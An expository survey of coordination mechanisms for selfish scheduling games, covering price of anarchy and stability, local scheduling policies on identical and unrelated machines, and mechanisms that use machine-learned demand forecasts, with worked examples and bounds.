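# Coordination mechanisms with machine-learned predictions for selfish job scheduling

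## How selfish job assignment loses efficiency, and what a mechanism may change

In a selfish scheduling game, each job's owner chooses the machine that will finish that job soonest. Owners ignore the delay their jobs cause to others on the same machine, so the resulting assignment is often slower overall than one a central planner would choose. A coordination mechanism is a rule, such as an order of service or an extra delay above a certain load, that a designer sets for the machines in advance to reduce this inefficiency. The designer normally has to set the rule without knowing how much work will arrive. Since 2022, researchers have also studied designers who have a forecast of that amount, typically from a machine-learning model, but the forecast may be badly wrong.

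### The scheduling game

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, the journal version of a 1999 conference paper, asked how much performance the Internet loses because its users and providers act for themselves, with no authority over them. As a first step, they studied a network of a few parallel links between one origin and one destination. Each user has some amount of traffic and picks a link for it, and the delay on a link equals its total traffic. They noted that this is a scheduling problem in which the links are machines, each user's traffic is a task, and everyone on a machine waits until its whole load is finished. Later papers use the network and scheduling terms interchangeably.

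In that literature, a "job" or "player" is a task together with the owner who decides where it runs. Each machine has a latency function ℓ(x), the delay that every job on the machine suffers when its load is x. Latency never falls as load grows. Much of the theory concerns affine latencies, ℓ(x) = ax + b, where b is the delay at zero load and a is the rate at which delay grows with load. The demand, r, is the total amount of work that arrives. An assignment of jobs to machines is an equilibrium if no job can lower its own delay by switching machines while the others stay put.

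Judging an assignment also requires a social cost. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the makespan, which is the longest delay of any job. Research on routing mostly uses the total delay, which is the sum over all machines of load times latency. The two measures give very different numbers for the same kind of game, so it matters which one a result uses. The examples in this section use total delay unless they mention makespan.

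The game comes in two versions, depending on the size of the jobs. An atomic game has finitely many jobs, each big enough to change the delay on the machine it joins. A player deciding whether to move such a job must count the delay it would add to the new machine. In a non-atomic game the jobs form a continuous flow, and each one has a negligible effect on delay. So in a non-atomic equilibrium with continuous latencies, all the machines in use have the same delay, and no empty machine has a lower one.

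Both versions are congestion games, a family that Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. In a congestion game, each player picks a set of resources and incurs the sum of their delays, and each resource's delay depends on how many players use it. A driver picks the roads that make up a route, while a job picks a single machine, so a scheduling game is a congestion game on parallel links. Rosenthal also showed that every atomic congestion game with equal-sized players has an equilibrium. His proof uses a potential function, a quantity that decreases whenever a player makes a move that reduces its own delay.

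### Two machines and one unit of work

In a simple example, non-atomic jobs with a total demand of 1 choose between two machines. At load x, machine 1 has latency x and machine 2 has latency x + 1, perhaps because the work needs one unit of time to reach machine 2.

At equilibrium, all jobs are on machine 1. The delay there is 1, and a job that moved to the empty machine 2 would also have delay 1, so no job gains by moving. No other assignment is stable, because if an amount y > 0 were on machine 2, its jobs would have delay 1 + y, while the delay on machine 1 would be 1 − y. The total delay at equilibrium is 1.

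A planner would instead minimize total delay. With x on machine 1 and 1 − x on machine 2, the total delay is x² + (1 − x)(2 − x) = 2x² − 3x + 2, which is lowest at x = 0.75. Machine 1 then gets 0.75 and machine 2 gets 0.25, for a total delay of 0.5625 + 0.3125 = 0.875. The total delay at equilibrium is 1/0.875 = 8/7 of this optimum, or about 14% more.

The planner's assignment is unfair, so it does not last when jobs choose their own machines. Three quarters of the jobs wait 0.75 on machine 1, while the rest wait 1.25 on machine 2 and would each wait less on machine 1. Dividing the flow into four atomic jobs of size 1/4 does not help. The job on machine 2 waits 1.25 but would wait only 1 as the fourth job on machine 1, so it moves.

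When a machine carries load x, a small piece of extra work suffers delay ℓ(x) and, per unit of its size, adds xℓ′(x) to the total delay of the work already there. Its owner considers only ℓ(x). The textbook chapter *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) proves that, under mild conditions, an assignment is optimal exactly when it would be an equilibrium if owners considered the full marginal cost, ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x). For the two machines, the marginal costs at load x are 2x and 2x + 1. At the optimum both equal 1.5. At the selfish equilibrium they are 2 on the crowded machine and 1 on the empty one, so moving a little work to the empty machine would remove twice as much delay as it adds.

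How much the selfish choices waste depends on how much work there is. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2012), in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, give closed formulas for the equilibrium and the optimum on any set of parallel links with affine latencies. Applied to the two machines, they yield these figures:

| Demand | Equilibrium loads (machine 1, machine 2) | Equilibrium cost | Optimal loads (machine 1, machine 2) | Optimal cost | Ratio |
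|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75, 0 | 0.5625 | 0.625, 0.125 | 0.53125 | 1.059 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.875 | 1.143 |
| 2 | 1.5, 0.5 | 3 | 1.25, 0.75 | 2.875 | 1.043 |

The planner starts to use machine 2 once demand passes 0.5, whereas selfish jobs use it only once demand passes 1. (On parallel links with affine latencies, the optimum always opens a machine at half the demand at which the equilibrium does.) The inefficiency grows between these two demands and peaks at exactly 1. Beyond that point the equilibrium uses both machines, and the ratio slowly falls back towards 1. A designer therefore needs to correct the equilibrium mainly at intermediate demands, and hardly at all at very low or very high ones.

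### How bad it can get

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed measuring the efficiency loss by dividing the social cost of the worst equilibrium by the optimal social cost. The price of anarchy (PoA) is this ratio in the worst instance of the class of games under study. The price of stability (PoS) is defined the same way, but with the best equilibrium instead of the worst. A high PoS means that the loss can be large even if someone could choose which equilibrium the players reach. The two-machine example has only one equilibrium, so both ratios equal 8/7 at a demand of 1.

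Even on two identical machines, selfish assignment can make the expected makespan 1.5 times the optimum. Suppose two jobs of size 1 each flip a coin to choose a machine. Neither can do better given what the other does, so this is a mixed equilibrium. The jobs choose the same machine half the time, giving a makespan of 2, and otherwise the makespan is 1. The expected makespan is therefore 1.5, while the optimum is 1. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that 3/2 is the worst possible ratio for two identical machines, for any number of jobs. With m identical machines, the price of anarchy grows like log m / log log m.

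In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou described what is now the standard bad case for total delay in non-atomic games. It resembles the two-machine example, except that the second link has a constant latency of 1. The first has latency x, and the demand is again 1. Everyone takes the first link and waits 1, so the total delay is 1. Splitting the flow evenly would reduce it to 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the ratio is 4/3. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) shows that no network with affine latencies has a higher ratio.

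The proof is short for parallel machines. Let f be the equilibrium loads and g the loads of any other assignment of the same demand. With each machine's delay fixed at its equilibrium value, no reassignment is cheaper, because every job is already on a cheapest machine. The sum of fℓ(f) over the machines is therefore at most the sum of gℓ(f). For an affine latency ℓ(x) = ax + b with a, b ≥ 0, gℓ(f) = gℓ(g) + ag(f − g). Since g(f − g) ≤ f²/4, the extra term is at most af²/4, which is at most a quarter of that machine's equilibrium cost. Summing over machines gives C(f) ≤ C(g) + C(f)/4, so C(f) ≤ (4/3)·C(g). In Pigou's network all these inequalities are equalities. The two-machine example stays below 4/3 because its second machine also slows down under load, so the planner gains less by using it.

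Selfish routing loses much more efficiency when latencies are steeper. If the first link in Pigou's network has latency xᵖ instead of x, the equilibrium still has a total latency of 1, while a planner can bring the total close to 0 for large p by leaving a small fraction of the traffic on the constant link. Roughgarden shows that the price of anarchy for polynomial latencies of degree p grows roughly like p / ln p, and that two-link networks of this kind are always the worst case.

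Atomic games behave worse, and their equilibria can differ in quality. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, proved that with affine latencies the price of anarchy is exactly 5/2. They give an example with three players and six resources, h₁, h₂, h₃, g₁, g₂ and g₃, where the delay of a resource is the number of players on it. Player i may take either the pair hᵢ, gᵢ or the triple made up of the next player's g and both other players' h (player 1 follows player 3). If all three take their pairs, each has a delay of 2. If all three take their triples, each h carries two players and each g carries one, so each player has a delay of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. This is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to the pair would be third on the h and second on the g, again for a delay of 5. The pairs are also an equilibrium, and an optimal one, so the total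 delay depends on which equilibrium the players reach.

The upper bound uses the same idea as the non-atomic proof. At equilibrium, a player's cost is at most what it would be if the player moved to its set in the optimal assignment. That move adds at most one user, the player itself, to each resource. Suppose a resource has p users at equilibrium and q at the optimum. Summing over players bounds the equilibrium cost by the sum of q(p + 1) over the resources, and for whole numbers q(p + 1) ≤ p²/3 + 5q²/3. The equilibrium cost is therefore at most a third of itself plus 5/3 of the optimal cost, so it is at most 5/2 times the optimal cost. The price of stability for the same class is only about 1.577.

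The figure of 5/2 is for congestion games in general, not for scheduling. The example needs players who take bundles of resources and who have different bundles to choose from. Fotakis (2008), in *Congestion Games with Linearly Independent Paths*, reports that when equal-sized players choose among parallel links that are open to all of them, the atomic price of anarchy equals the non-atomic one, which is 4/3 for affine latencies. The same therefore holds for equal jobs that may run on any machine.

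### What a coordination mechanism may change

The price of anarchy measures a loss of efficiency but does not show how to reduce it. *Coordination Mechanisms*, by Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati, first presented in 2004, models the problem of reducing it as a contest between a designer and an adversary. The designer fixes a cost rule for each machine, and the adversary then chooses the jobs. The jobs settle into an equilibrium, and the designer's score is the price of anarchy of the resulting game. The paper compares this with online algorithms, which must act before they have seen the whole input. Just as an online algorithm is judged against one that knew the input in advance, a coordination mechanism is judged against a planner who could assign the jobs directly.

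The designer can choose a machine's scheduling policy, which is the order in which it serves its jobs. The designer can also replace a machine's latency function ℓ with a modified latency ℓ̂ that is at least as high at every load. In the original paper, the adversary chooses the job sizes and the number of players is known. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga later let the adversary choose the total demand r of a non-atomic flow after the designer has committed to the modified latencies. The work on predictions builds on this version.

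A machine's rule may depend only on the jobs on that machine. Without this restriction the problem would be trivial, because the designer could use the loads on all machines to impose prohibitive delays on every assignment except the best one. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga remark that on parallel links such global information is enough to reach a ratio of 1 at any demand.

The scoring is also strict, because it divides the cost of the equilibrium, with the raised delays included, by the optimum under the original delays. This rules out a popular remedy from economics, which charges each user for the harm done to others by replacing ℓ(x) with the marginal cost ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x). On the two machines, this gives 2x and 2x + 1, and at a demand of 1 the jobs split 0.75 to 0.25, which is optimal under the original delays. But every job now bears a cost of 1.5, so the total is 1.5, compared with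 1 without intervention. If the charge is money that can be returned later, one may reasonably leave it out of the total, but a coordination mechanism makes jobs wait, and that time cannot be refunded.

Under these rules, a designer who knows the demand can achieve the optimal cost. Suppose the demand is certain to be 1. The designer leaves machine 2 unchanged, keeps machine 1's latency at x up to a load of 0.75, and makes it prohibitively high beyond that. The jobs then fill machine 1 to 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 go to machine 2. Jobs on machine 2 have a longer delay, but none would gain by switching, because the equilibrium test must use the delay a job would face after its move, and moving would push machine 1 past the threshold. No job incurs the raised latency, so the cost is 0.875, the optimum.

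Suppose the adversary changes the demand after the cap is set. At a demand of 0.75, all the jobs fit on machine 1, so the cap has no effect and the ratio stays at 1.059. The right cap for that demand would have been 0.625. At a demand of 2, machine 1 takes 0.75 and machine 2 takes the other 1.25, with a delay of 2.25. The total is 3.375 against an optimum of 2.875, a ratio of 1.174, compared with 1.043 without the cap. As the demand grows further, the ratio approaches 2, because machine 2 gets nearly all the work that the two machines should share. Each demand needs its own cap, and the best cap for one demand can be worse than no cap at another. The problem of unknown demand is to find a single set of delays that does tolerably well at every demand.

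The coordination mechanisms discussed here don't involve getting anyone to tell the truth. That is the usual aim of mechanism design, the branch of game theory in which a designer pays or penalises players who hold private information. A separate literature studies scheduling with selfish machine owners, who may misreport how fast their machines run.

### Adding a forecast

Assuming that an adversary picks the demand is pessimistic, since operators keep records of past traffic. In *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms*, Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2026) argue that in many settings one can predict traffic accurately from historical data. They give the designer a predicted demand r̄ alongside the latency functions. The designer sets the modified latencies from r̄, then the real demand r arrives and the jobs settle as before. A designer who fully trusted a forecast of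 1 might install the cap at 0.75, which causes trouble if the demand turns out to be 2.

Computer scientists met the same dilemma earlier in online problems, and their standard illustration is ski rental. Skis cost 1 a day to rent and 10 to buy, and the skier does not know how long the season will last. Renting for nine days and buying on the tenth costs at most 1.9 times the lowest possible cost in hindsight. Suppose the skier buys on the fifth day instead because the forecast is for a long season. If the forecast is right, the skier pays 14 when buying at the start would have cost 10, a ratio of 1.4. If the season ends after the fifth day, the skier pays 14 when renting throughout would have cost 5, a ratio of 2.8. Buying even earlier lowers the ratio when the forecast is right but raises the worst-case ratio when it is wrong.

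These two numbers are called consistency and robustness. *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020), an introduction to the field, defines an algorithm as α-consistent if its ratio to the optimum tends to α as the prediction error goes to 0, and β-robust if the ratio never exceeds β, however bad the prediction. For machines, a 1-consistent mechanism achieves the optimal cost whenever r = r̄, and a β-robust mechanism keeps the cost within β times the optimum for every pair of r and r̄. Without any mechanism, the cost is already at most 4/3 times the optimum for non-atomic jobs and affine latencies, so a designer who accepts a robustness above 4/3 risks exceeding that bound in exchange for the gains from a good forecast.

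Consistency has two definitions, and the difference matters a great deal for machine scheduling. The 2020 definition considers performance as the error goes to 0, while the survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) and the recent papers on coordination mechanisms consider performance at an error of exactly 0. The two agree if performance changes gradually with the error. If it jumps, an algorithm can be perfect at zero error and poor at any other, yet still have acceptable robustness and, under the second definition, acceptable consistency.

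*On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) gives an example of such a jump. A searcher looks for a target at an unknown distance along a line, with the help of a predicted distance. The worst case is a target just past the predicted spot, by an arbitrarily small margin, because a searcher who walks exactly as far as predicted and then turns round finds it only after a long detour in the other direction. The paper's remedy is to aim a random distance beyond the prediction, which smooths out the jump and keeps the same robustness but loses some consistency.

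This leads to a third requirement, which researchers often call smoothness, although the 2026 survey warns that the term has no fixed meaning. *Improving the Price of Anarchy via Predictions in Parallel-Link Networks* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the useful definitions for machines. It defines the prediction error as |r − r̄|, where r is the real demand and r̄ the predicted demand. A mechanism is smooth if its cost ratio is a continuous function of r, and error-tolerant if the ratio is continuous as long as the error stays below a limit that the designer sets.

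Demand is a continuous quantity, so a forecast of it will almost never be exactly right, and a guarantee that holds only at r = r̄ will almost never apply. The robustness guarantee does apply when the forecast is wrong, but it gives the same bound whether the forecast is off by 1% or by a factor of ten. To benefit from a reasonably good forecast, a designer needs some guarantee for errors between zero and the worst case.

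Each of these guarantees also depends on a choice of which equilibrium the ratio refers to. When latencies are continuous and jobs non-atomic, all equilibria are equally efficient, so the choice does not matter. It matters for atomic jobs, and also when the designer builds jumps into the delays. In the 2026 paper, Christodoulou and colleagues define consistency and robustness for a selected equilibrium, one that minimises a potential function, and use PoA-consistency and PoA-robustness for guarantees that hold at every equilibrium. The gap between the two can be large. A mechanism may be 1-consistent for the selected equilibrium, yet the jobs could end up in an inefficient one even when the forecast is perfect (r = r̄).

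## Machine scheduling policies that use no prediction

The earliest coordination mechanisms changed only how each machine serves the jobs that choose it, not its speed. For example, a machine might serve the shortest job first. Jobs on the same machine can then finish at different times, whereas in the basic game they all wait for the whole load to finish. In most of this work, the social cost is the makespan rather than the total delay.

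### Three jobs on two machines

For two identical machines and jobs of sizes 1, 2 and 3, the best makespan is 3, with the largest job alone on one machine.

Suppose both machines serve the shortest job first. The size-1 job finishes at time 1 on either machine. The size-2 job takes the other machine to avoid waiting and finishes at 2. The size-3 job goes last on either machine. It would finish at 5 behind the size-2 job and at 4 behind the size-1 job, so it joins the size-1 job, and the makespan is 4. Now suppose both machines serve the longest job first. The size-3 job finishes at 3, the size-2 job takes the other machine and finishes at 2, and the size-1 job queues behind the size-2 job and finishes at 3. The makespan is 3, which is optimal.

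The same reasoning gives the equilibria of either policy on any number of identical machines. Jobs choose machines in priority order, each taking the one where it would finish first. Later jobs cannot delay it, so it never gains by moving. Immorlica, Li and colleagues (2006), in *Coordination Mechanisms for Selfish Scheduling*, proved that the equilibria are exactly the schedules this greedy procedure can produce, so bounds on greedy algorithms are also bounds on the price of anarchy. On m identical machines the price of anarchy is 2 − 1/m for shortest-first and 4/3 − 1/(3m) for longest-first. With two machines, jobs of sizes 1, 1 and 2 reach the shortest-first bound of 3/2. Jobs of sizes 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 reach the longest-first bound of 7/6, since the last job finishes at 7 and the optimum is 6.

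In the paper that introduced coordination mechanisms, Christodoulou and colleagues also tried giving two machines opposite policies, one shortest-first and the other longest-first. This always produces an optimal schedule with up to three jobs, but not with four jobs of sizes 2 + ε, 2, 1 and 1 − ε, where ε is tiny. The largest job chooses the longest-first machine and the other three choose the shortest-first one, so the makespan is 4 − ε. Pairing 2 + ε with 1 − ε and 2 with 1 would give 3. Lee, Leung and Pinedo (2011), in *Coordination mechanisms with hybrid local policies*, worked out the exact price of anarchy for such mixtures.

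Christodoulou and colleagues used longest-first on every machine and added small delays to rule out equilibria in which jobs choose machines at random. Each machine holds finished jobs back very slightly, so that no job would finish at the same time on two machines. With nine machines, every release time on machine 8 could end in the digit 8, so a job due at 1.362 would leave at 1.368. Each job then has a single best machine, and the game has a single equilibrium. The price of anarchy falls from order log m / log log m to 4/3 − 1/(3m), plus an arbitrarily small amount.

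Immorlica and colleagues point out that under longest-first, an owner can gain by padding a job with empty cycles. The makespan bound does not capture this weakness. In the example above, the owner of the size-1 job could stretch it to 2.5. It would then run before the size-2 job and finish at 2.5 instead of 3, while the size-2 job would finish at 4.5, raising the makespan from 3 to 4.5. Under shortest-first, padding only moves a job further back.

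### What a machine may know

A machine's policy may use information only about the jobs on that machine. A strongly local policy uses only the time each job takes on this machine. A local policy may also use the times those jobs would take on other machines, but it cannot use information about which jobs are running there.

A non-preemptive policy runs each job without interruption or delay. A preemptive policy may interrupt jobs, run several in parallel, or deliberately leave the machine idle. Idle time lets the designer choose each job's completion time almost freely, as long as the machine has enough time to finish the work by then.

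Most lower bounds for non-preemptive policies also assume that the order of any two jobs does not depend on which other jobs are present. A deterministic policy with this property, called an ordering policy, follows a fixed priority list for each machine. The list may break ties by job ID. Policies that don't need IDs are called anonymous.

The level of information matters little on identical machines, where a job takes the same time everywhere, but a great deal on unrelated machines, where a job's time can differ from machine to machine. Immorlica and colleagues compared four strongly local policies in both settings and in two intermediate ones: related machines, where a faster machine is faster for every job by the same factor, and restricted machines, where each job takes a fixed time but can run only on some of the machines. In the table, Θ(·) means growth proportional to the expression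 in brackets, and all figures are for equilibria without randomization.

| Policy | Identical | Related | Restricted | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs wait for the whole load | 2 − 2/(m+1) | Θ(log m / log log m) | Θ(log m / log log m) | unbounded |
| Random order | 2 − 2/(m+1) | Θ(log m / log log m) | Θ(log m / log log m) | Θ(m) |
| Shortest-first | 2 − 1/m | Θ(log m) | Θ(log m) | Θ(m) |
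| Longest-first | 4/3 − 1/(3m) | between 1.52 and 1.59 | Θ(log m) | unbounded |

Longest-first can lead to a bad equilibrium on unrelated machines, even with two jobs. Job 1 takes 1 unit of time on machine 1 and 1,000 on machine 2, and job 2 takes 1,000 on machine 1 and 1 on machine 2. If each job is on its slow machine, both finish at time 1,000. A job that moved to its fast machine would be the shorter one there, so it would run second and finish at 1,001. Neither job moves, although the optimal makespan is 1. The same assignment is stable if every job finishes only when its machine has processed all its jobs. It is not stable under shortest-first, because a job that moved would run first and finish at time 1.

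The makespan under shortest-first is at most m times the optimum. If the jobs are listed in order of completion, each job could have gone to the machine where it runs fastest and started there once the earlier jobs were done. Each job therefore adds at most its fastest time to the makespan, so the makespan is at most the sum of all the fastest times. The optimum is at least that sum divided by m.

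### Lower bounds on unrelated machines

Azar, Jain and Mirrokni proved in *(Almost) Optimal Coordination Mechanisms for Unrelated Machine Scheduling* that every strongly local ordering policy has a price of anarchy of at least m/2, so a factor of order m is not specific to shortest-first.

Their instance is a chain of machines. The jobs in group j can run on machine j or on machine j + 1, where they take j times as long. All the jobs that can run on a given machine take the same time there, so a strongly local policy can order them only by their IDs. The adversary assigns the IDs so that each machine runs any jobs from the previous group first. If every group j runs on machine j, each group takes 2 units of time, so the optimal makespan is 2.

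At equilibrium, half of each group spills over to the next machine. Machine 2 spends 1 unit of time on jobs from group 1. Machine 3 spends 2 units on jobs from group 2, which run at half speed there. In general, machine j spends j − 1 units on spillover jobs before it starts on its own group, so the last machine finishes at time m or later. The policy runs the spillover jobs first because it has no information that they should run on another machine.

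A local policy does have that information, but it still cannot guarantee a makespan within a constant factor of the optimum. Consider four machines and three jobs of size 1. Job A can run on machine 1 or 3, job B on machine 2 or 4, and job C on machine 1 or 2. If A takes machine 3, B takes machine 4 and C takes machine 1, every job finishes at time 1. But suppose A is on machine 1 and B on machine 2, and both have priority over C. They finish at time 1 and have no reason to move, while C finishes at time 2 on either machine. Doubling the number of machines allows one more job in the longest queue, so with m machines the worst makespan is log₂ m while the optimum stays at 1. Each job runs equally fast on both of its machines, so comparing running times does not help the policy decide which job should go first.

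Azar and colleagues extended this example to every local ordering policy. The adversary picks jobs to suit the policy's priority lists, which gives a lower bound of order log m. Caragiannis (2018) reports in *Efficient coordination mechanisms for unrelated machine scheduling* that the proof by Azar and colleagues contained an error, which Fleischer and Svitkina later fixed. The journal version, *Optimal Coordination Mechanisms for Unrelated Machine Scheduling* (2015), keeps the bound.

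### Ranking jobs by inefficiency

Azar and colleagues also found a local policy that matches this lower bound up to a constant factor. Each machine serves its jobs in increasing order of inefficiency, which is a job's running time on that machine divided by its running time on the job's fastest machine.

In the chain instance, spillover jobs on machine 3 have inefficiency 2, those on machine 4 have inefficiency 3, and so on. These machines' own jobs have inefficiency 1 and now go first, so jobs cannot pile up.

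The general bound comes from tracking how fast the remaining work shrinks. Let OPT be the optimal makespan, and let the minimal work of any piece of a job be the time that piece would take on the job's fastest machine. The claim is that the minimal work remaining at equilibrium at least halves in every period of length 2·OPT.

In each period, the machines finish at least as much minimal work as remains at the end. Consider one machine and the jobs that the optimal schedule would put on it but that are still unfinished when the period ends. Let f be the lowest inefficiency of these late jobs on this machine. The job with inefficiency f would need at most OPT to run here. Since it would not finish earlier by moving here, the machine must have been busy with jobs of inefficiency f or less until at least OPT before the end of the period. The machine therefore completed at least OPT/f of minimal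 work in the first half of the period. The late jobs all fit on this machine within OPT in the optimal schedule, and each has inefficiency at least f, so together they contain at most OPT/f of minimal work. The machine thus finished at least as much minimal work during the period as its late jobs still contain, and adding up over all machines gives the result.

The total minimal work is at most m·OPT at the start, so after about log₂ m periods at most OPT is left. Any unfinished job could then move to its fastest machine, where only jobs of inefficiency 1 can run before it, and finish within another 2·OPT. The makespan is so at most (2 log₂ m + 4)·OPT. With 1,024 machines the proof gives a factor of 22, whereas the price of anarchy of shortest-first is at least 512.

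The policy has a serious drawback, which is that the game may have no equilibrium without randomisation. The owners can then go on switching for ever, and the bound has nothing to apply to. Azar and colleagues give an instance with five jobs on four machines. They also give a simpler one, with two machines and three jobs, for ordering policies in general. Machine 1 serves the jobs in the order A, B, C, and machine 2 in the order C, A, B. The running times are:

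| Job | On machine 1 | On machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 16 |

Start with A and B on machine 1 and C on machine 2. B finishes at 28, so it moves behind C on machine 2 to finish at 26. C, which finishes at 16, moves behind A on machine 1 to finish at 14. Since C has left machine 2, A can move there, ahead of B, and finish at 10 instead of 12. B now finishes at 20, so it returns to machine 1, where it goes ahead of C and finishes at 16. This delays C to 18, so C returns to machine 2 and finishes at 16. A, now behind C, would finish at 26, so it returns to machine 1 to finish at 12, and the jobs are where they started. In the two remaining assignments, all the jobs share one machine, and neither is stable.

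Azar and colleagues restored equilibria with a preemptive policy. Each machine divides its time equally among about log₂ m virtual machines. One virtual machine takes jobs with inefficiency from 1 up to 2, the next takes those from 2 up to 4, and so on, and each runs its jobs shortest first. A job with inefficiency m or more never finishes. If the owners of n jobs take turns choosing their best machine, they reach an equilibrium within n rounds. The price of anarchy rises to order log² m, partly because each virtual machine gets only a small share of the real machine's time even when the others are empty.

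### Choosing completion times directly

In work first presented in 2009, Caragiannis stopped treating the policy as an order of service and wrote down a formula for each job's completion time. Such a formula is feasible if no job finishes before the machine could have done the work, because the machine can always hold a finished job back. The simplest of the three mechanisms in the paper is BCOORD. A job with inefficiency e on a machine with total load L finishes at

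e^(1/p) · L,

where p is a whole number of about log m. With p = log₂ m, even a job that runs m times slower than on its fastest machine finishes at only 2L.

This mild penalty works because owners who minimise their own completion times also push down a quantity close to the makespan. Each owner picks the machine that minimises e^(1/p)·L. Raising this formula to the power p and multiplying by the job's fastest running time does not change which machine is best for the job, so the owner also minimises t·L^p, where t is the job's running time on the machine. Up to a factor of about p + 1, t·L^p is the amount the job adds to the sum of L^(p+1) over all machines. For large p the biggest load dominates this sum, and when p = log₂ m, the (p+1)-th root of the sum is less than twice the biggest load.

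BCOORD is anonymous and has a price of anarchy of order log m / log log m, which is below the lower bound for non-preemptive local policies. It is unknown whether its games always have an equilibrium. Caragiannis found a cycle in which three jobs keep switching machines and gain each time, which rules out a potential function. However, some moves in the cycle are not the best available, so an equilibrium may still exist. The price of anarchy bound covers only equilibria without randomisation, and equilibria in which job owners randomise can be worse.

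The other two mechanisms give up some efficiency to guarantee equilibria. ACOORD uses the BCOORD formula but counts only the load of jobs whose IDs are no higher than the job's own. Jobs with higher IDs therefore don't affect a job's choice, so the jobs settle in order of ID and reach an equilibrium after n rounds of best choices. Its price of anarchy is of order log m. CCOORD needs no IDs. It replaces L^p with a different polynomial in the running times of the jobs on the machine, chosen so that the game has a potential function. Its price of anarchy is at most of order log² m, and its price of stability is at most of order log m. All three mechanisms need the number of machines to set p. With a constant p instead, the bounds become m^ε, where ε can be any small positive constant.

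The choice of polynomial in CCOORD is expensive. With p = 10, a job that is alone on its fastest machine finishes only after about 4.5 times its running time. Caragiannis and Fanelli (2016), in *An almost ideal coordination mechanism for unrelated machine scheduling*, found a better polynomial and called the resulting mechanism DCOORD. Give each machine a score

V = (p · L^(p+1) + sum of t^(p+1) over its jobs) / (p + 1),

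where L is the machine's load and t is a job's running time there. To find a job's completion time, compute how much V would fall if the job left the machine, divide by the job's fastest running time, and take the p-th root.

Suppose p = 2 and a machine holds two jobs with running times 1 and 2, both on their fastest machine. The machine's score is (2·27 + 1 + 8)/3 = 21. Without the shorter job the score would be 8, so the shorter job finishes at √((21 − 8)/1) = √13 ≈ 3.6. Without the longer job the score would be 1, so the longer job finishes at √((21 − 1)/2) = √10 ≈ 3.2. Both jobs finish after time 3, the machine's total load, so the schedule is feasible. A job alone on its fastest machine has no delay. If the shorter job could run in time 0.5 on another machine, it would finish here at √26 ≈ 5.1 instead.

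The sum of all machines' scores is a potential function. When a job moves, the sum changes by the job's fastest running time multiplied by the change in the p-th power of its completion time. The sum therefore falls whenever a job moves to finish earlier, so owners who keep making improving moves must eventually reach an equilibrium.

The potential also explains the small price of stability. V always lies between p/(p + 1) times L^(p+1) and L^(p+1), so the assignment with the lowest potential has nearly the lowest possible sum of L^(p+1), and hence a makespan within a constant factor of the optimum. With 1,024 machines and p = 10, the proofs give bounds of about 3.6 times the optimum for this equilibrium and about 39 times for the worst one. The second bound is larger than the 22 for ordering by inefficiency, but DCOORD guarantees an equilibrium without IDs, and one of the equilibria the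 jobs might reach is good.

| Policy | Preemptive | Equilibrium always exists | Needs job IDs | PoA | PoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order by inefficiency | no | no | yes | Θ(log m) | no bound given |
| Virtual machines, shortest-first | yes | yes | yes | O(log² m) | no bound given |
| ACOORD | yes | yes | yes | Θ(log m) | Θ(log m) |
| BCOORD | yes | unknown | no | Θ(log m / log log m) | no bound given |
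| CCOORD | yes | yes | no | O(log² m) | O(log m) |
| DCOORD | yes | yes | no | O(log m) | O(1) |

Caragiannis and Fanelli report a lower bound by Abed and Huang of order log m / log log m on the price of anarchy for the makespan, where m is the number of machines. The bound applies to all deterministic coordination mechanisms, including preemptive ones, so no deterministic policy can achieve a constant price of anarchy. BCOORD has an upper bound of the same order, so it is within a constant factor of the best possible.

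### Total completion time

A constant price of anarchy is possible when the social cost is the sum of the jobs' completion times. In the example with sizes 1, 2 and 3, this sum is 7 under shortest-first and 8 under longest-first, so shortest-first has the lower total even though its makespan is worse.

In the chain of machines, the equilibrium is much worse when measured by makespan than by total completion time, because the last few machines finish very late but hold a tiny share of the jobs. The makespan ratio grows without limit as the chain gets longer, but for long chains the total completion time at equilibrium is only about 1.25 times what it would be if every group stayed on its own machine.

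*Inner Product Spaces for MinSum Coordination Mechanisms* (Cole, Correa and colleagues, 2010) proved the first constant bounds of this kind for unrelated machines. Its social cost is the sum of completion times, weighted by each job's importance. Under Smith's rule, each machine runs its jobs in increasing order of running time divided by weight, which is shortest-first when the weights are equal. The weighted sum at any equilibrium is then at most 4 times the optimum. No deterministic, non-preemptive, strongly local policy without added idle time can guarantee a lower factor. Shortest-first can therefore be a poor policy for unrelated machines or the best of its class, depending on which social cost is used.

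The factor of 4 still holds when an owner controls several jobs and wants to minimize their weighted total completion time. Abed, Correa and Huang (2014) proved this for a broader notion of equilibrium in *Optimal coordination mechanisms for multi-job scheduling games*, and showed that no non-preemptive policy does better.

### Machines that do not know how long jobs will take

All the orderings above depend on running times, but a job's owner may not know how long it will run, or may have reasons to misstate it, as the padding example showed. *Non-clairvoyant Scheduling Games* (Cohen, Dürr and Nguyen, 2011) studies policies that work without this information. One serves jobs in random order. Another, EQUI, runs all the jobs on a machine in parallel and gives each an equal share of the processor.

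Under equal sharing, each other job on a machine delays a given job by the smaller of their two sizes. If the jobs of sizes 1 and 3 share a machine, the smaller finishes at time 2 and the larger at time 4. The three-job example has two kinds of equilibrium, in which no job gains by moving. The makespan is 3 if the size-3 job is alone and 4 if the size-2 job is alone.

On unrelated machines, Immorlica and colleagues showed that running jobs in random order, which requires no knowledge of running times, has a price of anarchy between m − 1 and 2m − 1. This is within a constant factor of shortest-first, and no strongly local ordering policy can improve on either by more than a constant factor. The price of anarchy falls substantially only when a machine also knows how fast its jobs would run on other machines.

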